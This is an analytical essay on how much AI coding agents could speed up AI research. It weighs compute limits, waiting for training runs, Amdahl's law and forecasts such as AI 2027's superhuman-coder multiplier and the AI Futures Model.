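Researchers at AI companies tend to think compute would hold them back. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies. The interviewers asked what would happen if 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

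The five researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most said that running experiments would be the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Greenblatt's formula, applied far outside its intended range, gives software progress 42 times as fast. The researchers' guesses correspond to a σ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. They stressed their uncertainty, and the interviewers had found all of them through their own professional contacts, but their view that compute would be the main limit draws on experience of running the experiments.

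Their answers also show that faster coding would help most with small experiments. These mostly take time to code, so researchers could run many more of them. Large experiments mainly require compute, and researchers remove most of the bugs in small trials beforehand, so faster coding saves much less.

The value of those small experiments depends on whether their results carry over to large models. One interviewee said that generative adversarial networks, an older method of generating images, can fail at small scale and work at large scale. Another example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested such an idea only on small models would have discarded it, no matter how quickly it coded the test.

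Anson Ho of Epoch AI discusses an experiment that measured this effect for the transformer. The experimenters compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced in language models, to see how much less compute the transformer needed for the same performance. It needed 6.3 times less with a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, which the experimenters estimate is about the size of large training runs, gives a factor of more than 20,000.

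Most of that total comes from the transformer and from a better division of the compute budget between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Ho concludes that much of what researchers have measured as software progress came from running these two ideas on ever more compute. If so, faster researchers on a fixed supply of chips would lose this source of progress, because both training compute and experiment compute would stop growing.

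The extrapolation is bold, since the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and for LSTMs fewer than 10^17. The transformer is also a poor example of an idea that small tests would miss, because any lab that saw a sixfold saving at the smallest scale would try a larger run. Ideas that look promising in small models and then disappoint in large ones are probably a more common problem. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Faster coding produces more of these false leads along with more good ideas, and exposing each false lead takes a large run.

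Ho leans towards the view that compute strongly limits progress, but notes that better training data may explain much of recent progress. Models improved during the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by ideas that depend on scale.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson accepts that experiments matter, but he thinks abundant AI labour could get far more out of a fixed supply of chips. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1, which would let software progress go more than 30 times as fast before compute limited it. His estimate is for AI that can do every part of research, so an AI that only codes would deliver only some of the gains he describes.

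Faster coding helps most directly with running smaller experiments. Each test needs its own scripts and checks, and when writing them takes a day, ten small tests can take more of a researcher's time than one large one. Agents remove that obstacle. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from a series of small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such predictions. They call the evidence on compute as a bottleneck mixed, and say the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Faster coding lets a lab run the small tests, but researchers still need to know which results will hold up in a model a thousand times larger.

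Choosing and designing experiments better would also save compute, but this takes research judgement. A researcher who notices that two planned runs would answer the same question saves one run without writing any code. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much there is to gain. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that random noise in the results limits any improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a great deal. An agent can write a program that stops a run when its score falls behind, but the rule for stopping has to come from someone who knows that runs that start slowly sometimes finish best.

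Removing bugs depends partly on coding and partly on judgement. Suppose a fifth of a lab's experiment compute goes to runs spoiled by coding errors. Perfect code would leave 1.25 times as much compute for useful runs, which would make software progress 1.11 times as fast. But one interviewee used "bug" more broadly, to include an experiment that runs perfectly but turns out to have been designed to answer the wrong question. Faster coding doesn't prevent these mistakes, and it may lead to more of them if researchers think less before each run.

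More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Some of the work of improving them is engineering, which agents already do well. In Anthropic's exercise, for example, they speed up a small training program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% efficiency, perfect code can only double its output. Doubling the work done by every chip would be like doubling experiment compute, which makes software progress 1.37 times as fast. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that companies' large runs already use their chips very efficiently, which would leave less to gain. New training methods, such as one that needs a tenth of the compute, don't have this limit, but inventing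 them takes ideas as well as code.

Another objection is that efficiency gains should not count at all, because companies use better algorithms to train more capable models as well as to repeat old experiments with less compute. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest run, an algorithm that improves both equally leaves the number of useful experiments unchanged. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, but algorithms kept improving. A commenter answered that an individual company could still have kept up its own experiments by spending more, which would explain the steady progress just as well. Davidson believes that individual companies' training runs also outgrew their compute supplies, but he says he is not confident.

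Finally, some ways of improving AI need few chips. Forethought's interviewees mentioned better prompts and the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or check its work. One also thought that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose, is limited more by talent than by compute. Davidson argues that AI progress needs only one workable approach, and abundant labour would shift to whichever depends least on chips. The software around a model is mostly code, so faster coding would help this approach more than the others.

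Cunningham and colleagues explain why such a burst might not last. Suppose developing a model involves two processes that each use compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. By Amdahl's law, the compute used by the other process then limits how far the total can fall. They expect AI to help more where checking a result takes little compute, as in making finished models run faster, than where it takes a lot, as in designing new architectures.

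Much of the saving in compute therefore comes from choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. An uplift of 2 that comes entirely from coding probably speeds up software progress less than one that comes from doing every part of research twice as fast, and a σ of 0.5 to 0.7 seems to fit this case better than Davidson's range. With σ in that range, software progress is about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.46 under Greenblatt's formula, so for coding alone the dispute over σ matters less than the dispute over the exponents.

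### The chips that agents use

Coding agents also run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $600 worth of agents a day, which comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the daily amount was $7,000, which comes to $1.75 million over the same period. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so the chips probably cost it less. Until June, agents' total running time across its research organisation was below the staff's total working time, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long.

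OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must therefore have been 1% or less at the start of the year. The current share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it from any company.

Greenblatt's formula gives an idea of how much speedup could be lost when agents take compute from experiments. If agents take a fifth of a fixed supply of research compute, a researcher uplift of 2 makes software progress 1.32 times as fast instead of 1.46. If they take half, the figure drops to 1.07, and at about 57% the lost experiments cancel the whole gain. A company would presumably stop well before that point or move chips over from serving customers. Models that need less compute to run would reduce the agents' share, while agents that work longer on each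 task would increase it.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose during 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Use of coding agents also rose, but OpenAI cautions that its available compute grew significantly over the same period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even if coding had not changed. The measure also counts a ten-minute test the same as a week-long run, so a shift towards small experiments would raise it without any more compute. The number of experiments per chip, grouped by experiment size, would show much better whether faster coding lets researchers run more experiments on the same compute.

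An episode in August suggests that chips were scarcer than ideas for using them. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to training them by reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Training of other models quickly offset about 85% of the drop. If coding had been the main constraint, many of those chips would probably have sat idle while people wrote code for new experiments. The evidence is weak because it covers only one week and one kind of training, and the replacement runs may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced. But OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

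## Waiting for runs to finish

Even a lab with spare chips has to wait for its experiments. If the researcher on the arithmetic project can't choose the next test without knowing whether easy examples help, that test can't start until the first run ends. More chips let the next test start sooner only if they shorten the first run.

### The critical path

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. It sets the earliest date a project can finish, so speeding up any other step doesn't change that date. Suppose a training run needs a new dataset, which takes four weeks to prepare, and a new training program, which takes two weeks to write. If different people do these jobs at the same time, only the dataset is on the critical path. An agent that writes the program in an afternoon frees a programmer for two weeks, but the run still starts on the same day.

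If a researcher's experiments each take two days of coding, five days of running and one day of analysis, and the researcher needs each result to decide what to test next, all eight days are on the critical path. Instant coding cuts each round to six days, so ten rounds take 60 days instead of 80, a speedup of 1.33. Yet the researcher's own work falls from three days per round to one, a threefold gain. Halving the run time would save 2.5 days per round, more than the two days saved by instant coding.

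Coding is often off the critical path. If the code is ready on Wednesday and the cluster has no room until the following Monday, faster coding saves no time. Even when the next experiment depends on the current result, the researcher may be able to write its code during the run. Suppose the result will be yes or no, and each answer needs a different follow-up. The researcher can code both follow-ups during the five-day run, so the round takes six days without AI help. Agents would shorten it only if there were more possible follow-ups than a person could code in five days.

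With enough chips, the researcher could run both follow-ups alongside the first experiment and discard the one that proves irrelevant. Two rounds then take six days instead of twelve, but use three runs instead of two. Each further round doubles the number of new runs, so doing five rounds at once takes 31 runs, and doing ten takes 1,023. The researcher also has to be able to list the possible results in advance.

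### Several projects at once

A researcher with only one project would be idle for five days out of eight, so most would start others. With three projects, the researcher is always busy and gets a result every three days. Each project's round now takes nine days, because a finished run sometimes has to wait until the researcher is free. With instant coding, each round needs only one day of the researcher's time, so they can keep six projects going and get a result every day.

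The number of results triples, which is Amdahl's limit when coding takes two-thirds of working time. But the time to get each result falls only from nine days to six, and a discovery that needs ten results, one after another, still takes 60 days. The lab also needs enough chips for five runs at once, up from an average of 1.7.

Three times as many results are probably less than three times as valuable, because the researcher launches each experiment while five others are still running and can't use their results to design it. Someone who worked on one project at a time would know the result of every earlier experiment before planning the next.

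### The slow corporations

In the example, only coding gets faster, but if AI did all of the research, the thinking between runs would speed up too. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much this would help by first imagining a company with much slower staff. Their three companies use the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100, a widely used AI chip.

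| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Like a current frontier company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

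AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, so each does 50 years of work in a calendar year. SlowCorp is an imagined company whose people get only a week's work done in a year.

Greenblatt and Lifland expect NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's total progress in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp seems at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they conclude that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times. The comparison quantifies Greenblatt's argument that extra labour is unlikely to stop helping just above its present level.

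The comparison allows for diminishing returns to headcount by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, and AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger than NormalCorp's. This is roughly like assuming that output grows with headcount to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and to the power 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so each step multiplies output by about 3.

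The thought experiment sets aside waiting for runs. Taken literally, it lets AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years training a model on 50,000 chips. The real company would have to finish the same training in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if it can spread the job over that many. One commenter doubted that ten times as many chips would generally make a run ten times faster, because moving data would become the bottleneck. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the difference in training time between the two companies, but it matters a great deal for elapsed time. Staff who think 50 times as fast could do 250 days' worth of thinking during a five-day run.

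Another commenter challenged the intuition about SlowCorp, which would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to complete a normal pretraining run. The commenter argued that SlowCorp would fail largely because today's methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips. A company that had always worked under these constraints might complete its pretraining in a day and leave far more of the tuning to software. The commenter thought it would still be slower than NormalCorp but could not guess by how much.

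This objection weakens the tenfold estimate considerably. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and could ask the same question about a company like NormalCorp. But such aliens would have adapted their methods to their own speed, so the gap between them and us could be much smaller than the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp. The estimates of 10 and 20 also assume that AI does all the research, so the gain from faster coding alone should be far smaller.

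### Deep and wide trees

Under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, commenters also disagreed about how far discoveries depend on one another. One described research as a tree of discoveries. If the tree is deep and narrow, most discoveries have to wait for an earlier one, so faster workers make little difference. If it is wide, a lab with enough computing power can explore many branches at once and get around any slow step. The commenter thought people were mostly trading intuitions, with one side guessing a speedup of about 1 and the other about 5. They suggested building simple models of such trees.

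In a very simple model based on the invented researcher's timings, suppose a discovery takes twenty experiments. In the deepest possible tree, each experiment depends on the last, so they take 160 days, or 120 with instant coding, a speedup of 1.33. In the widest possible tree, all twenty are independent. One researcher then needs 60 days for the coding and analysis, and the runs happen while the researcher works on other experiments. With instant coding, all twenty runs start on the first day and finish after 5 days, and the analysis takes another 20, for a speedup of 2.4. Faster coding therefore helps much more in a wide tree, provided that the lab has enough chips for twenty runs at once.

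Another participant doubted that such models would add much to economists' estimates and to what can be learned from how labs already divide their work. Those estimates usually include a penalty for adding workers, because people duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. One commenter compared this to a manager who hires nine women to have a baby in one month, and warned that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied using an exponent of 0.4, which they said was about the harshest penalty they had heard of. With that exponent, 50 times as many workers count as about 5 times as many.

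For the researcher whose results tripled, an exponent of 0.4 would reduce the gain from 3 to 1.55, and an exponent of 0.7 to 2.16. The true loss is probably smaller, because one person running several projects is less likely to repeat their own work than separate teams are to repeat each other's.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a fixed exponent can't describe very large workforces. A factory with twice as much of everything can make at least twice as many goods, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. Economists' standard models allow for some of this waste, but they still assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so a large enough workforce could make progress at any speed.

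Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. He therefore proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the effort available and the effort that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. A lab can raise the second with what he calls "parallelization technology", such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents.

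This limit arises in AI research partly because some computations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Labs can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Trammell slightly overstates the constraint in writing that more chips allow more experiments at once, but that only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten each one.

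The other reason is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. AI agents have an advantage, because new copies can start with all the information the others have and share complete records of their experiments. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. GPT-5.5's 650 similar variants in the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this concern.

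Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of research effort has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing the work. He worries mainly about a sudden explosion in the number of AI researchers. If faster coding only doubles or triples what today's researchers produce, labs may stay well below his ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is. He says the question has "barely been studied" and proposes an experiment in which ever larger groups of agents work on the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period. The results would show when additional agents start mostly repeating each other's work.

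### The time between rounds of research

Waiting also limits how quickly AI can help to improve its successors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of this feedback loop its "generation time". A round that depends on new chip-making technology can take decades, one that depends on better pretraining takes months, and one that depends on redesigning the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same.

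Suppose a lab takes six months to produce each generation of its model, with two months of coding, three of training and one of analysis and decisions, all in sequence. If each generation is 1.5 times as good as the last by some measure, the model becomes 2.25 times as good in a year. Instant coding would cut the generation time to four months, and three generations a year would make the model 3.4 times as good. Further improvements in coding agents can't shorten the remaining four months, but they could raise the gain per generation by letting the lab build more improvements into each model. If each generation were twice as good as the last, even two generations a year would make the model four times as good.

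A lab can also try to shorten the other steps. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given ability sooner, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Ord shows mathematically that a minimum generation time rules out a "singularity", in which a measure of AI ability grows beyond every limit by some finite date. Only a finite number of generations fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however fast the gains per generation grow. A singularity would need generation times that shrink quickly towards zero. For example, if the first generation took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years.

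Ord thinks it highly unlikely that labs could keep shortening the loop like this. But a minimum generation time still allows very fast exponential growth, and he warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year. The need to wait for runs is therefore a strong argument against literal singularities but a much weaker one against rapid progress.

### How long labs wait

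No frontier AI company appears to have published how long its researchers wait for runs, or what share of a project's elapsed time the runs take up. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training hold back progress, and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

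Final training runs can take three months or more, according to outside estimates. In July 2025, Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected this growth to end around 2027, when runs would reach roughly nine months. A longer run gets more work out of the same chips, but to finish by a given date it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms.

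If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, a run that lasts L years and ends on a given date has a value proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If faster coding made software progress 1.4 times as fast, the best length would fall to about 6.5 months. Faster coding could therefore shorten the longest runs indirectly, by making the methods they started with go out of date sooner.

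The length of a final run is a poor guide to how long researchers wait, because they can work on other things while it runs, and many of the experiments they base decisions on are much shorter. Companies could measure the delays by recording when the code for each experiment was ready, when the run started and ended, and when someone launched the next experiment that depended on its result. If finished code often had to wait for free chips, faster coding would have saved little elapsed time on those experiments.

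## Forecasts of what a superhuman coder would deliver

Research judgement, experiment compute and waiting time all limit the gain from faster coding, and forecasters have tried to combine these limits into one number. The best-known attempt is in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a small team's scenario of how AI might become superhuman within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that an AI with superhuman coding skills would make software progress about 5 times as fast. With a coding share of one half, Amdahl's limit and Greenblatt's exponents give only 1.46. Most of the gap comes from the gains the two forecasters expect from applying abundant coding labour to a fixed supply of chips.

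### The milestones and their multipliers

A superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Under the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include implementing an experiment but not coming up with it or deciding whether to prioritize it.

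Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company that uses AI in its research with an otherwise similar company that doesn't. If one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Neither company can train on significantly more compute than before, so the multiplier measures software progress. They attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, so a multiplier of 5 would make overall progress about 3 times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5).

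| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 |
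| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task much better than the best human | 2,000 | |

The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and its median date for superintelligence is about a year later. The coding multiplier mainly affects the first step. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work gets done, four years of human research take about five months. If it rose from 1.5 to 25 instead, the same research would take about eleven months.

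In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones in the story but otherwise mainly explained their reasoning. He and Kokotajlo call the figure of 5 "just a guess".

### How the forecasters arrived at 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into selecting experiments (including interpreting the results) and implementing them (coding, running and monitoring). They assume that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, because the agents would be faster and far more numerous than human coders. Coding would then take almost no time, so they ask how fast the rest of the cycle could go. They give no figure for coding's share of researchers' time.

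In the lab they imagine, one big training run takes most of the chips. Several teams share the remainder, and each does a small training run about once a week. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments. Faster coding can't add many runs of the same size because the chips are already busy, so the gain has to come from using the chips better. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate five effects:

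| Effect of abundant coding labour | Factor |
|---|---|
| The lab can temporarily give its most valuable project all the chips | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams use smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Agents prevent bugs, stop bad runs early and use chips more efficiently | 1.2 to 2 |
| Experiments test more variables or rule out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Agents share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

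Their simulation combined these into a factor of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They lowered this to 5 after considering what the calculation left out, including any help a superhuman coder would give with choosing experiments.

The largest effect depends on how well a team can use extra chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that if a team that normally gets 20% of the chips got all of them today, it would be only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, they expect the same increase in chips to make the team about 5 times as fast. But other work also takes time. In the invented eight-day round, with two days of coding, five of running and one of analysis, instant coding would leave six days. Five times as many chips could at best cut the run to one day, which would shorten the round from six days to two, a speedup of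 3.

The company also has to stop its other projects while one team has all the chips. If five equally valuable projects each had 20% of the chips, making one five times as fast and stopping the rest would gain nothing. Even if the team did go five times as fast, a 1.5- to 3-fold gain would require its project to be 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as the average one. Someone with good research judgement would have to pick that project.

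The forecasters assume that saving compute through smaller experiments and reduced waste speeds up research in direct proportion. That would be right if compute were the only remaining constraint, but people would still be choosing and interpreting the experiments. Applying Greenblatt's compute exponent to only these two effects lowers the total from 5.8 to about 3.6.

There is also evidence that multiplying separate effects gives totals that are too high. The five researchers Forethought interviewed estimated similar effects one by one for a company with vastly more AI labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that these estimates multiply to about 14 on average, while the researchers' direct estimates of the overall speedup average about 5. If the estimate of 5.8 for a superhuman coder is too high by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted estimate is about 2.9.

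Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into the same problem with the superhuman researcher. They multiplied separate effects to get a factor of 417, rejected it as too high, and relied on two calculations from surveys instead. The first starts with staff who work 30 times as fast on the same chips. Based on small informal polls, they guessed that a tenth of the compute would slow researchers to 40% of their present speed. They extrapolated this to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, so staff who worked 30 times as fast would make progress about 7 times as fast. Their formula gives 26%, though, or a factor of nearly 8. Adjusting for more copies, greater skill and less diversity brought their total to a factor of 26. The second calculation, based on the direct answers in Forethought's interviews, gave 24.

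The multiplier of 250 comes from research judgement alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the value of better colleagues. The median answers implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research judgement of its best person rather than its median person. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, which gives roughly another factor of 10.

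### The coding share a fivefold gain would need

Under strict Amdahl's law, instant coding makes researchers five times as productive only if coding took 80% of their time. If coding is 100 times faster instead of instant, it must have taken 81%. Some specialised engineers may spend that much of their time coding, but the estimates for people who run experiments are far lower, at 50% to 60%.

Even a coding share of 80% would not be enough for the forecast, because its factor of 5 is for software progress on a fixed supply of chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, a fivefold speedup in software progress takes a researcher uplift of about 19. Under strict Amdahl's law, that uplift requires a coding share of 95%. Letting code replace other work narrows the gap but does not close it. If the coding share is one half and coding becomes 100 times faster, software progress is 1.9 times as fast when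 the elasticity between code and other work is 0.5, and 3.5 times as fast when it is 1.

Most of the gain therefore has to come from better use of chips. If instant coding doubles researchers' output, raising the software progress multiplier from 1.46 to 5 takes about 15 times as much useful compute from the same chips. This estimate is rough because Greenblatt's labour exponent already includes some of the ways people economise on compute. Still, a lab could gain much less than a factor of 15 by removing bugs and idle time, so most of the increase would have to come from better-designed or better-chosen experiments.

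Kokotajlo and Lifland had heard the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast. They reply by imagining an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up implementing them. If implementation took half of researchers' time, the law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2, yet much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress.

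The reply is correct, because Amdahl's formula counts hours, and better choices of experiments make each hour more valuable. But a superhuman coder is defined as excellent at implementing experiments and need not be any better at choosing them. The example therefore supports the multipliers of 25 and 250 much better than the multiplier of 5.

### Newman's objection

The software engineer Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, argued that the multipliers require AI to speed up nearly everything a lab does. The forecast's median times to superintelligence without AI help add up to well over a century, but AI 2027 fits that work into a few years. Speedups of 1,000 or more are possible only if almost no slow step remains. Newman wrote that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

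Newman thought the split between selecting and implementing experiments was too simple. Developers also collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and evaluate safety, and some kinds of data may need outside experts. Excellent choices of experiments can make up for slow coding, but not for every other slow activity. Newman also expected AI to learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well, so for a long period it would mainly be good at coding.

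In the comments, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little or no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work goes as slowly as before, and the whole process can speed up at most a hundredfold.

### Which replies apply to coding

Much of the discussion under Newman's post was about definitions. One commenter pointed out that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to outperform research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, including the ones it is worst at. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that a few skills could be weaker, as long as the AI still did the whole job at the required speed. That requirement justifies a very high coding uplift because it rules out bottlenecks within coding, but work outside coding would not get any faster.

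The same commenter argued that Newman's ten difficult activities stop being a limit once AI can do the whole job. A superhuman researcher is at least as good as people at those activities and works 30 times as fast. If those activities make up 1% of the work and everything else takes no time, research goes 3,000 times as fast instead of 100. This follows from Amdahl's formula, since the remaining 1% takes a thirtieth as long, but it requires an AI that can replace people in every activity. The commenter accepted that the variety of tasks limits the speedup from a superhuman coder, but doubted that this would change the overall forecast much.

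The commenter used pure mathematics as an example to separate this point from the problem of scarce chips. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed, no slow human step would remain, and progress should be more than 1,000 times as fast. An argument against equally large speedups in AI research would therefore have to rest on compute. The commenter thought that perfect implementation and much better research judgement could together make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same compute. A superhuman coder would provide perfect implementation, but not necessarily much better judgement.

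Automating all the thinking would also leave some physical work. Another commenter noted that chips, cables and network connections fail during large training runs and that technicians have to replace them. Superhuman coders can move a job to working machines while technicians make the repairs.

Another objection was that Amdahl's law might limit people as much as AI. Human research may be slow because of one activity that people are especially bad at. In a commenter's example, 199 activities take people a year each and one takes 100 years. An AI that is half as good as people at some of the 199 but 100 times better at the slow one could finish in two years, if all the activities can happen at the same time. Newman replied that AI research doesn't depend so heavily on a single sequential activity.

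For coding alone, this argument works only if coding is the slow activity. Even then, the next-longest step would soon set the pace.

Newman replied that running a weak agent faster, or in more copies, may not help if the task needs a skill the agent lacks. If AI is poor at deciding which experiment to run next, Newman argued, even a very large number of fast agents might help little with that decision, and people would still have to make it. A company whose AI coded perfectly but did nothing else well would be in this situation.

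By the end of the exchange, Newman accepted that the objection came down to two narrower claims: people would take longer to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher than the forecast allows, and the speedup from coders alone would be less than fivefold. In the follow-up *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman admitted misunderstanding the term "superhuman AI researcher" and still found the highest speedups hard to accept, but said this might be a failure of intuition. The criticism of the fivefold estimate still stands, because none of the replies shows how a coder would speed up work other than coding.

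### A later model with separate parts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding, research judgement and experiment compute as separate quantities. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research judgement determines how much it learns from them. This research improves software, but each further improvement is harder to find. Each improvement in coding agents also adds less than the last, because the company runs short of experiment compute.

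The model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An Automated Coder doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap to run as a superhuman coder.

With median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the corresponding AI 2027 model. About two years of the difference came from smaller speedups before coding is fully automated, and another year came from including experiment compute. The old model assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, so a lasting twofold speedup in research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in effective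 compute (training compute adjusted for better software) would bring half the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the speedup started at 1.1 and ended at 5, it would already be 2.3 at the halfway point. The new model gives lower values before full automation, partly because its developers found a bug in the old calculation.

The revision doesn't settle how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. The model's 90% interval runs from a factor of 2, which would be a tight limit, to a factor of 201, which would be almost no limit. Lifland also notes in *AI Futures Model* that the model leaves out the possibility that companies with abundant labour could get around the chip shortage by moving to research that needs less compute. That is close to the "smaller experiments" effect in the original 5.

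In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began to forecast the Automated Coder from coding uplift. The full model gives a median uplift of 32 at that milestone, but Kokotajlo uses 20 in a simpler calculation because companies can also use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. He estimated that the uplift was 2 and that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and he assumed that this exponential growth would continue. The excess would need about 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, so coding would be fully automated after about 21 months. Requiring an uplift of 32 would add less than four months.

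Under strict Amdahl's law, research would speed up much less than coding over those 21 months. With a coding share of one half, raising the coding uplift from 2 to 20 raises researcher uplift from 1.33 to 1.90. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress at full coding automation is then 1.4 times as fast as without AI, or 1.7 times as fast if code can partly replace other work, with an elasticity of 0.5.

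The project's dates for full coding automation have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, and the group's estimates had moved slightly earlier again by the summer. With one forecaster's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The forecaster lowered this to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. The summer version also accounts for the fact that companies must train a model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast progress after full coding automation less likely.

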